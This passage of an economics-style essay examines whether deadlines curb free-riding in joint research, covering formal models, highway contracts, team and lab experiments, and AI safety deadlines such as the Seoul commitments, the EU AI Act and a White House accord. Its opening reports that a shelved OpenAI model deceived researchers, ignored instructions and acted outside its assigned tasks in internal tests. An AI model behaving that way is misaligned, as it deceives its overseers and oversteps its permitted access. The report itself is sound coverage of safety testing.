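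OpenAI also cancelled the planned October 2026 launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tests. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. It would otherwise have been a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

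Missing this date probably hurt OpenAI less than missing a review deadline hurt the FDA. OpenAI had set the date itself and could drop it without losing a fixed source of funding. It also had other models to sell. According to Gangwar, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

The fault also came to light before the launch. In the example at the start of this section, a laboratory that only suspects a fault expects to lose 6 by delivering the method unchecked. If it knows the fault exists, it expects to lose 30, far more than the 5 it would lose by being late. A company may therefore hold back a model that has plainly failed a test, but still give its testers too little time to find a less obvious fault because it is under pressure from a launch date. In joint safety research, where a false claim of success could do great harm, partners could reduce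 that pressure by agreeing on the tests and how long they will take before setting the date.

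## Whether effort really rises as a deadline approaches

The case for a deadline depends on the prediction that partners who have been waiting for each other will start working once the date is near. People do hurry before deadlines, as the drug reviewers did. But a late burst of work is a sign of free-riding only if a well-run team would have started sooner, and the models differ on whether it would.

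In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the team does best when partners work as hard as possible from the start, but self-interested partners with a distant deadline do little until it approaches. Külpmann finds that effort rises just before the deadline whatever the project, even under the plan that is best for the team. The models differ mainly in the cost of effort, which is proportional to effort in Bonatti and Hörner's model but rises with the square of effort in Külpmann's, so that working twice as hard for a day costs four times as much.

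### A rush that is good for the team

Suppose the breakthrough requires an unknown total amount of effort from the two laboratories. Each receives 1 as soon as their combined effort reaches that total, and nothing if the deadline comes first. Each sees only its own effort, and working at rate a lowers its payoff by c × a² a year. The hazard rate, h, is the rate at which further effort succeeds when all earlier effort has failed. Assume for now that h is constant and that the laboratories do not discount the future.

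On the last day, a laboratory has nothing left to wait for. It raises its effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings, so 2ca = h. Earlier on, as in Bonatti and Hörner's model, a success also costs it V, the payoff it could expect from continuing, so the condition is 2ca = h(1 − V). V is larger when more time remains, so effort is lower. Working out how V grows with the time left gives Külpmann's solution for each of n partners:

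a = 1 / (2c/h + (2n − 1)h(T − t)/2)

Here T − t is the time left before the deadline. With h = 1, c = 0.5 and a two-year deadline, effort develops as follows.

| Time left | Laboratory without a partner | Each of two partners | Each of two partners in the team optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One year | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Six months | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
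| Chance of success by the deadline | 75% | 84% | 96% |

The self-interested partners quadruple their effort over the two years, but effort rises fivefold in the team optimum, and even a laboratory without a partner doubles its effort. Free-riding therefore doesn't cause the rise, though it does keep the partners' effort below the team optimum at every point.

A better way to detect free-riding is to compare partners with people who do the same work alone. In the example, each partner starts at half the effort of a lone laboratory and matches it only on the last day.

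Külpmann advises managers not to punish late effort when nobody knows how much work a project needs. The rush before a deadline does not justify setting an early one either. These laboratories lose nothing by finishing later, so a later deadline would raise their payoff by letting them spread the work over more time.

The hazard rate may also change as the work goes on. Suppose the laboratories know that exactly one of ten materials works, and they test them one at a time. The chance that the next one works is 1 in 10 at first and 1 in 5 after five failures, and success is certain after nine. Work done today makes tomorrow's work more productive, which encourages the other partner and offsets some of the free-riding. If the project may be impossible, however, each failure lowers the chance that further work will succeed, so past effort discourages the partners.

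Effort can fall for a while only if the hazard rate falls and the partners discount the future. Külpmann gives examples in which a project has a 5 per cent chance of being impossible. Partners reduce their effort as failures accumulate, then increase it again before the deadline. In some of these examples, effort in the team optimum is below the self-interested level for part of the time.

A funder may be able to influence which kind of project the partners have. Külpmann suggests counting a project as successful once the partners have tried every reasonable approach, even if none worked. Each failure then brings them closer to finishing. Külpmann also recommends small teams for projects in which failure discourages the partners, and larger teams for those in which it encourages them.

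### Highway contractors

Highway construction records show in unusual detail how people work under a deadline. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied 466 contracts for road and bridge work in Minnesota between 1996 and 2005. State engineers recorded the hours worked, the weather and any delays each day. A typical contract was worth about $1.2 million and lasted 37 working days. Contractors owed a fixed sum for each day beyond the number allowed.

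Under such a contract, one more day of work brings no penalty before the deadline and a full day's penalty after it. Contractors with quite different luck may therefore all finish on the same day. In Minnesota, 11 per cent finished exactly on time, 55 per cent early and 34 per cent late. When a job needed more work than expected, contractors worked faster. Those who finished exactly on time faced higher penalties than those who just missed or just beat the deadline. They also worked faster, although the difference in speed falls just short of statistical significance.

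Lewis and Bajari estimate that doubling the penalty would cut the chance of finishing late by around 20 per cent. They could not assign penalties at random, so other differences between the contracts may account for some of the effect. The state charged a penalty in only 24 per cent of late contracts, because its engineers often waived it once drivers could safely use the road.

This is good evidence that contractors respond to a deadline, but it does not show that their effort rises as the date approaches. Lewis and Bajari mainly compare average work rates across contracts, and their model assumes that each contractor chooses a single rate for the whole job. The contractors also had no partner to wait for. Each knew that it could do the job and would have to pay any penalty itself.

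The study suggests that a fixed date is a weak incentive where every day matters. Lewis and Bajari estimate that the existing penalties bring a benefit of about $26,000 per contract over having no time incentives, including the value of drivers' time. Charging contractors a tenth of the traffic delay cost for every day of work, starting with the first, would bring a benefit of $267,000. A daily charge gives a contractor who is ahead of schedule a reason to keep hurrying, much like the shrinking reward that Campbell and colleagues propose for partners.

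### Teams that change course halfway

Teams may also respond to a deadline by changing how they work. In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight real teams from their first meeting to their last, including student project groups, a bank task force and a group of hospital administrators. Gersick attended and transcribed every meeting. Each team settled on an approach almost at once and kept to it until about halfway to its deadline. It then dropped old habits and reworked its plan in a short burst of activity, rather than progressing steadily from one stage to the next. Gersick attributes these changes to the members' awareness of time and deadlines.

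In the models, partners respond to how much time is left, so the halfway point has no special importance. With a two-year deadline, the laboratories that were unsure whether their project was feasible started full-time work 3.7 months before the end. With a four-year deadline, they would start no earlier than 3.7 months before the end. Gersick's teams changed course at about the midpoint, whether they had a few days or several months. Their timing looks more like a planning habit than a calculation about what a partner might do.

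Seers and Woodruff argued in 1997 that the pattern comes from people pacing a task under a deadline rather than from how groups develop. If they are right, people working alone should show it too, and it would be little evidence about free-riding. Okhuysen and Waller (2002), in *Focusing on midpoint transitions*, studied the pattern in 80 experimental groups. They see this pacing as useful for ambiguous tasks because it gives members a chance to stop, evaluate their work and consider other strategies.

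Gersick's teams could also have changed their plans at the midpoint without working any harder. Transcripts of their meetings do not show how many hours each member worked between meetings.

### Experiments with a shared search

Experiments can separate free-riding from ordinary pacing by changing what people gain from each other's work. Hoelzemann and Klein did this with 100 subjects in Sydney, who searched in groups of two or three. In some groups, all members had the same chance of a good outcome, so each could learn from the others' attempts. In the other groups, members could learn nothing about their own chances from each other's results.

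The subjects left some of the searching to others. At beliefs where theory predicts free-riding, members of pairs searched 51 per cent of the time when they could learn from each other and 78 per cent when they could not. The figures for groups of three were almost the same. But these subjects saw each other's choices and earned money only from their own successes. They also didn't know when a game would end, because it stopped at a random moment, after two minutes on average. The experiment therefore shows free-riding, but not how a deadline affects it.

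An earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee, *Be My Guinea Pig*, gave pairs of players only two periods and made searching cheaper for one of them. When only one player searched in the first period, at least 96 per cent of the time it was the player the theory predicted. People can apparently work out who should go first when their costs differ.

Other experiments involve projects that grow steadily, like the laboratories' database. Hoelzemann and Klein describe one by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, in which people contributed to a shared good that built up over time. Contributions broadly followed the theory, although people also seemed to react to how the group had behaved earlier.

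*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) is the closest test of Bonatti and Hörner's model of a partnership. In the experiment, 384 students played 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. In the version with a joint project, the project had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and a breakthrough paid each partner €13. Each round had two stages, and in each stage students chose how much effort to make, at a cost that rose with the square of the effort, up to €2. Some students could see what their partner had done in the first stage, and others could not.

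| Joint project | Effort in the first stage | Effort in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, hidden effort | 34% | 65% |
| Students, hidden effort | 61% | 34% |
| Theory, visible effort | 10% | 77% |
| Students, visible effort | 71% | 27% |
| Team optimum | 100% | 0% |

In this experiment, late effort would be a sign of free-riding. If both partners do all they can in the first stage, a feasible project is certain to succeed, so if it fails, they know it is hopeless and should stop. Self-interested partners would instead hold back at first and work harder in the last stage, but the students did nearly the opposite.

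However, the students did not achieve much more overall; their successes just came earlier. With hidden effort, the averages imply that a pair with a feasible project would succeed about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in theory. In the second stage, the students worked less than was in their individual interest, even given how pessimistic they had become.

The students also worked harder in the first stage when their partner could see their effort, although in theory visible effort makes partners hold back. The difference, 71 per cent compared with 61, is only borderline significant. The students who could see each other's effort did understand the reason for holding back. They lost confidence in the project when a partner had worked hard without success, and they expected their partners to react in the same way. Brütt thinks they worked hard anyway partly to set an example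 and establish a norm.

Students worked almost twice as hard as predicted even when nobody could see them, which setting an example cannot explain. Brütt suggests that they cared about the pair's result as well as their own. Laboratories with large budgets and rival interests may be less generous than students who risk at most €2 in a stage. But if real partners resemble these students, they wait for each other less than the models assume, so there is less waiting for a deadline to remove.

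### Deadlines that people set for themselves

Much of the best-known research on deadlines concerns people who work alone. In 2002, Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that deadlines helped people who had three weeks to proofread three texts. Participants earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, people in another chose their own, and the third group had only the final deadline. The group with evenly spaced deadlines did best, and many of those who chose their own set early ones.

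Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated this proofreading experiment, which was the second study in the original paper. They registered their methods in advance and recruited 124 participants. As in the original, most participants who could choose their deadlines set binding ones, but the main result did not replicate. Deadlines had no detectable effect on the number of errors found, the number of days late or the amount earned. A nearly identical experiment with 120 participants the year before had given virtually the same results.

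The replication was not exact. The original instructions no longer existed, so Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct them. They also moved the work online and doubled the payments. Many participants never handed in all their work, and even those with evenly spaced deadlines returned only 52 per cent of the texts. The results vary too much to rule out a small benefit from deadlines, but an effect as large as the original one should have shown up.

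The same two economists, Bisin and Hyndman, had already studied deadlines with a different task in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2019). They paid students to put lists of 150 or 200 words in alphabetical order. Some had one week for a single list, and others had two weeks for three. Many students chose binding deadlines, but neither those deadlines nor ones set by the experimenters raised the number of lists completed. Many students started close to the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time. Those who gave up on one list rarely tried the next.

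Intermediate deadlines can make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham that offered people $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60 per cent finished when they could arrange the hours as they liked, compared with about 40 per cent when they had to complete roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. The weekly minimum left less room to make up for a bad week.

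All of these experiments are about self-control. Nobody else could proofread the text or sort the words, so the participants had no reason to wait for a partner. An early deadline could help them only by stopping them from putting off work they wanted to finish, whereas the laboratories' problem is that each may wait for the other to do the work. Both the original result and the failed replication are therefore weak evidence about whether deadlines help partners.

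Bisin and Hyndman trace some of the failures to students who overestimated their ability to finish a list and to keep going after a mistake. The partners in the models know how hard the work is and how likely it is to succeed, so they never start too late by accident. Real partners might make the same mistake as the students, and a deadline that leaves them just enough time in theory would then produce fewer successes than the models predict.

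### The missing comparison

A test of Bonatti and Hörner's claim about deadlines would need partners who share the result, cannot see each other's effort and don't know whether the project is feasible. It would also have to give some partners a different deadline from others. None of these studies meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Shared result | Hidden effort | Uncertain feasibility | Comparison of deadlines |
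|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Bajari | No partner | No partner | No | Different penalties |
| Hoelzemann and Klein | Information only | No | Yes | No |
| Brütt | Yes | For some pairs | Yes | No |
| Bisin and Hyndman | No partner | No partner | No | Yes |
| Hyndman and Bisin | No partner | No partner | No | Yes |

Brütt's experiment comes closest to testing this, but every pair had two stages. A follow-up could give some pairs two stages and others ten, and have some students work alone under the same dates. If partners waited longer than lone students with ten stages, and the gap was smaller with two, the deadline would be reducing free-riding. If both groups simply worked harder near the end, Külpmann's explanation would be enough.

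Campbell and colleagues' prediction needs a further test, in which partners can hide a success until the deadline. Neither Brütt's experiment nor Hoelzemann and Klein's allowed this. In Brütt's, a breakthrough ended the project and paid both partners, and in Hoelzemann and Klein's, subjects could see each other's earnings. It is therefore unknown whether real partners would stay silent for as long as the model predicts, or whether the others would keep working if they suspected a hidden success.

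## Whether a deadline will be kept

In the models, work stops at the deadline. Real partners can agree the day before to carry on, and they often have good reason to. Expecting an extension does harm long before then, because the partners wait for each other as if they had no deadline.

The two laboratories that are unsure whether their method exists would be tempted to extend their deadline. If they have found nothing by their best deadline, 4.3 months after the start, they still put the probability that the method exists at 0.66. A laboratory on its own would continue until that probability fell to 0.5, and the team should continue until it fell to 0.25. If the two set a new deadline at 4.3 months, the best one would be 2.4 months later. Both would work at full capacity until then, and each would gain 0.13.

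After those 2.4 months the belief is 0.57, and extending the deadline by another month is worthwhile. The next extension is twelve days. If the laboratories believed each new date to be final, they would work full-time for 8.3 months in all and stop when the belief reached 0.5. Each would get 0.37, compared with 0.265 under a deadline that holds and 0.41 in the team optimum.

A funder would therefore do very well if it could repeatedly fool the laboratories, but they can anticipate the extensions. If they foresaw 8.3 months of full-time work, each would expect so much from the other that a unit of its own effort at the start would return only 0.36, less than its cost of 0.50. Even if they foresaw only the 2.4-month extension, the return would be 0.41, still below the cost, and both would begin by waiting.

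Doubt about whether the deadline will be kept does some of the same damage. If the laboratories see an even chance of one final extension, the funder has to set the deadline at 2.9 months instead of 4.3 to get full effort from the first day. If they are certain of the extension, no initial deadline is short enough to get full effort from the first day.

If the partners expect every deadline to slip, they effectively have no deadline, which lowers their payoff by only about 2 per cent but makes the search far slower. A funder in a hurry therefore cares far more than the partners do about keeping the deadline, and should not let them decide whether to keep it.

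### An extension that would hardly ever be needed

The deadline looks safer for the laboratories that know their method exists and can hide a success. By their best deadline of 1.79 years, at least one of them has succeeded 97 per cent of the time. After a success, neither laboratory wants to continue, because a second success would bring it 0.4 for a cost of 0.5. They would want an extension only in the other 3 per cent of cases, when neither has succeeded.

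Suppose the laboratories would grant themselves an extension in those cases, and see each other's successes from then on. Carrying on would then be worth 0.50 to each. If neither laboratory has succeeded yet, a success raises a laboratory's payoff from 0.50 to 1, which only just covers the cost of the work. If its partner has already succeeded, a success adds 0.4, too little to cover it. So once there is any chance that the partner has succeeded, the expected gain from working is less than the cost, and the laboratories will not keep up full effort for any length of time.

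The partners had been working to avoid both ending up with nothing. An extension makes that outcome much less bad, which undermines their incentive to work even though they would need the extension only 3% of the time. A funder who plans to be strict except in hardship cases could face this problem.

### Projects that grow

A funder can also prolong a project by asking for more work, without announcing an extension. *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2014) models a manager who decides how large a project must be before it counts as finished. The team can see how much is done and gets its reward at the end, so it works harder as the end gets closer.

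The manager weighs the value of another feature against the time it takes to add. Near the end the team is working fast, so the extra wait is short, but the feature is worth just as much as before. The manager therefore asks for it, even if adding it would have seemed too slow at the start. The team foresees this and works less from the first day.

Suppose two laboratories share half the project's value between them and everyone discounts the future at 30 per cent a year. A manager who can fix the requirements at the start chooses a project that takes 4.2 years. A manager who can recognise a finished project only on seeing it ends up with one that is 36 per cent larger and takes 5.5 years. That manager's payoff is 7 per cent lower than with fixed requirements, and each laboratory's is 18 per cent lower.

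One remedy is to let the laboratories choose the project's size. They bear the cost of the work, which rises as they speed up, so their preferred size stays the same throughout. They pick a project that takes 3.5 years. This is smaller than the manager would like, but the manager loses only 3.5 per cent, about half the loss from the lack of commitment. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that the manager should delegate the choice unless the manager can commit early enough.

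Laboratories that have been cooperating closely can also protect themselves by making it known that they will go back to acting in their own interests if the project passes a certain size. The manager then has little to gain from exceeding that size and stops there.

Requirements are hardest to fix in advance when the work is new. Georgiadis and colleagues mention the first iPod, whose requirements Steve Jobs reportedly kept changing during the project. In such a project, a funder who announces a deadline without saying what must be ready by then has committed to very little.

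### Funders who know too much to stop

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) looks at a funder who cannot promise to stop paying. An entrepreneur needs a steady flow of money to find out whether a project is feasible, but can pocket the money instead of spending it on the project.

Suppose the funder can see what happens to the money but cannot prove it in court. If the entrepreneur pockets a round of funding, both know that the project has not been tried, so it looks as good as before. The funder then has the same reason to pay again as it had last time, and the entrepreneur can repeat this for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, pocketing 1 a year for ever is worth 10, and a success would end that income.

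If the funder cannot see how the money is used, it treats every failed round as an honest failure. Its belief in the project falls whatever the entrepreneur does, so it stops paying after a limited number of rounds. The entrepreneur knows this and has less to gain by stalling. The funder must pay extra for the entrepreneur's private knowledge, but Bergemann and Hege find that the benefit of a firmer stopping point outweighs this expense. At every level of belief, a funder who cannot see how the money is used releases it at least as readily as one who can.

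In this model, funding ends too early even if the funder cannot commit to stopping. Near the end, each round has to repay the funder and also give the entrepreneur as much as they could have pocketed, so the belief that the project is feasible has to be twice as high as it would otherwise need to be. If the result is worth five times what it costs on average to get it from a feasible project, work should continue until that belief falls to 20 per cent, but funding stops at 40 per cent. A funder who watches the entrepreneur also slows the payments before then, because slower payments make stalling less rewarding.

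In the published version, also called *The Financing of Innovation*, Hege and Bergemann (2005) describe the choice of whether to watch the entrepreneur as one between weak commitment and the cost of private information. Not watching substitutes for a firm deadline, so a funder who already has one has less need to avoid watching. In the 2001 version, watching becomes the better choice if something else limits the available time to a short enough period. The model has one entrepreneur and no partners, so it covers stalling to keep receiving money but not waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

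### What makes a date hold

A law can stop the partners from extending a deadline themselves, but the body that wrote the law can change it, and the partners can ask it to do so. Officials may also choose not to enforce the law, just as Minnesota's road engineers waived the penalty for most late contractors.

A deadline is harder to postpone when the funding expires, because the people spending the money usually cannot give themselves more time. But they can spend it all by the date without finishing useful work, as the year-end purchases of US agencies showed.

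Concern for its reputation can make a funder keep a deadline if it has other projects coming. Suppose the funder who discounts the future at 30 per cent a year has just reached the 4.3-month deadline without a result. One extension would be worth 0.21 to this funder if the laboratories believed it to be final. But if later partners then expected extensions too, each later project would be worth 0.24 instead of 0.39. With two such projects about to start, the funder would lose 0.30 in total, so it does better to refuse. If it has no later projects, it has no reason to refuse, and the laboratories know that.

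Some dates depend on events that nobody in the partnership controls. A spacecraft bound for Mars has to leave when the planets are in the right position, or wait about 26 months. An international summit will open on the announced day whether or not everyone is prepared. Such an event fixes the date, but the partners can still arrive with unfinished work.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

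Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months later, and OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the fifth of computing power it had been promised.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not strictly missed the deadline. But it never attached a consequence to the date, such as ending the work or cutting the budget, and it announced no dated steps along the way. The models give no reason to expect much from a goal of this kind. Only OpenAI could enforce the promise. It fell short on the promised computing power long before the deadline, and outsiders could not see how much the team received.

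### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The deadline set at Seoul was easier to check. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, and at what point it would refuse to develop or release a model.

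METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can explain at most nine. Four of those nine companies, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published only in the first ten days of February, and the Paris summit opened on the tenth.

xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, let that date pass too, and produced a final one in August 2025. A December 2025 assessment by Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies' frameworks against criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. That is a demanding standard for documents of a new kind, but it suggests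 that publishing a framework by the date and having a good one were quite different achievements.

The commitments carried no penalty, and companies that missed the date do not seem to have lost much standing. Mistral AI had signed at Seoul but was not on METR's list in March 2025. In November 2026 it was among the nine companies that signed a new statement alongside nine governments, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

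The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Its signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, build a shared public repository and set up early warning systems. They set no deadline for any of these steps.

### The European Union's dates

The EU missed a deadline in its AI Act, although European dates ought to be firmer because the Act is a law with fines. The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025 explaining how developers of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July, ten weeks late.

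The delay did limited harm, because the duties still began on 2 August 2025, as planned, and the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by then. Companies had about three weeks to read the final text before the duties applied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to start a year after the duties did.

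Another set of dates in the same law was not kept. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but the work was delayed into 2026.

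In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a postponement. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

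It was reasonable to delay the rules when the standards were not ready, and the laboratories' first extension would also be reasonable given the circumstances at the time. But such delays make the next deadline less credible. A company that had paid to be ready for August 2026 gained less from it than it expected, while one that had waited came out ahead, and both may remember this as December 2027 approaches.

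The two European cases differ in whether the duties depended on the late document. Developers of general-purpose models had duties that began whether or not the code existed. The high-risk rules depended on standards from bodies that would pay no fine for being late, so when the standards missed their date, the rules missed theirs too.

### The White House accord

The most recent case is from the United States, where six AI companies signed what the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a review by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety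 commitments*. The document leaves open turning its measures into laws or regulations, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out, and that possibility is the closest thing it has to a penalty.

The accord had no dates at first. The government's AI task force began work in October on what *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes as a 120-day timetable. On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

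The board review also has a 31 January deadline, but the wording is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

None of these dates had arrived in the first week of December. The companies will probably meet most of them, because they helped set the dates and four weeks is long enough to sign a contract with an auditor. It is much less clear what the auditors will do. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give the auditor little access to its models, and still keep its promise.

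Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is still a good one. Financial auditors work to common accounting standards and can lose their licence, while the accord leaves each company to choose and pay its own auditor.

A deadline for the first audit reports would help, provided the companies first agreed on the tests and the auditor's access. Otherwise, the deadline could cause the same kind of trouble as hurried drug reviews.

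### Dates met on paper

A company meets a deadline in form if it produces the promised document or makes the promised appointment by that date, and in substance if the document or appointment serves its purpose. Outsiders can usually check the form within a day, but judging the substance may take years.

| Promise | Date | In form | In substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of superalignment | July 2027 | Not yet due; the team ended in May 2024 | Reportedly never got its full computing power |
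| Seoul: safety frameworks | February 2025 | About twelve of twenty companies | Low marks in an outside assessment |
| EU: code of practice | 2 May 2025 | Ten weeks late | Ready before the duties began; most leading developers signed |
| EU: standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | Missed | Not ready to support the rules on time |
| EU: rules for high-risk uses | August 2026 | Negotiators agreed on December 2027 and August 2028 | Too early to judge |
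| White House: external auditors | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due | No date for finishing an audit |

The code of practice was late but still achieved most of its purpose, whereas some companies met the Seoul deadline with documents that achieved rather little. Judging only by whether deadlines were met would wrongly rank those documents above the code. A funder who rewards only punctuality would get more work like the draft xAI delivered on time in February 2025.

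The deadlines that companies met in form were also for work that didn't require solving a hard problem, such as writing a framework or hiring an auditor. A company can do either by a given month if it is willing to. Only OpenAI's goal required a breakthrough, and being willing doesn't guarantee a breakthrough by July 2027.

### What the record can show

Nobody knows what these companies would have done without a date, so these cases are not enough to conclude that voluntary dates fail and legal ones slip. Some of the nine companies that published frameworks after Seoul might have done so anyway, perhaps a few months later and with more care. Comparing the companies that signed with those that did not would not separate the effect of the date from the effect of being willing to sign.

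The timing is better evidence that the date had an effect. Four large companies published their frameworks within the same ten days, just before the summit, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the summit date. Drug approvals bunch before a review deadline in the same way. The date probably moved some publications forward or back, but the timing doesn't show that the frameworks made anything safer, or that fewer would eventually have been published without the date.

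The record provides even less evidence about waiting for a partner to do the work. Each company had to write its own framework and has to hire its own auditor, so it cannot leave the job to a competitor. These cases can show whether AI companies meet deadlines, which the argument for setting one depends on, but they don't test Bonatti and Hörner's claim that a deadline gets partners to start work sooner.

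Anthropic and OpenAI may soon provide a slightly better comparison, because they have signed both the White House accord, which now has dates, and the Paris Declaration, which has none. Both agreements call for outside scrutiny of their models. If by the summer of 2027 the two companies have auditors at work but have published nothing in the promised standard format, the dates may be the reason. But the auditors would probably come first even without dates, because a company can hire an auditor with a single contract, while a common format requires many companies and governments to agree.

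## Whether joint AI safety research meets the conditions for a useful deadline

A deadline can get AI companies to publish a framework or hire an auditor, but each company does those jobs for itself. The economic case for deadlines is about joint work, which one partner can leave to another. AI developers do a little joint work and plan to do more.

### What developers do together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which prevented many errors but made the models less useful. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut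 off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but it still allowed access for safety tests.

Neither company could leave its share of the work to the other, because each was running its own tests on a rival's product. This kind of exchange depends more on goodwill than on a deadline.

Developers also pool money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023, starting with just over $10 million for outside researchers. Two months later, OpenAI launched a separate $10 million programme, which included one-year fellowships for graduate students. Anthropic and OpenAI have both contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute started in 2025. The researchers' grants end on set dates, but the companies' own work continues.

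The most ambitious plan is for a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies had been talking for several weeks and needed no exemption from competition law (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). US regulators had already signalled doubts about granting one.

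The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without the government and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December, the plan has a rough launch date and is not yet late.

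According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set rules for how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, and would decide which outside auditors are qualified. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees US brokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, but nobody has yet said what powers the AI body would have. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. They also expect Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models to be outside the first round of evaluations.

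### Slowdowns of a fixed length

Some proposals would stop or slow the development of more capable AI for a set time so that safety work can catch up. The best known is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to jointly develop shared safety protocols during that time. No leading laboratory paused. The letter did not specify what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

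A US executive order in June 2026 created a 30-day window in which companies can give national security agencies early access to their models. It is voluntary, and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. He would combine it with compulsory risk assessments and suggested that the government could have the power to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

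At the other extreme, researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). They recommend an agreement among all the major powers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, doesn't specify how long development should take. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option exists.

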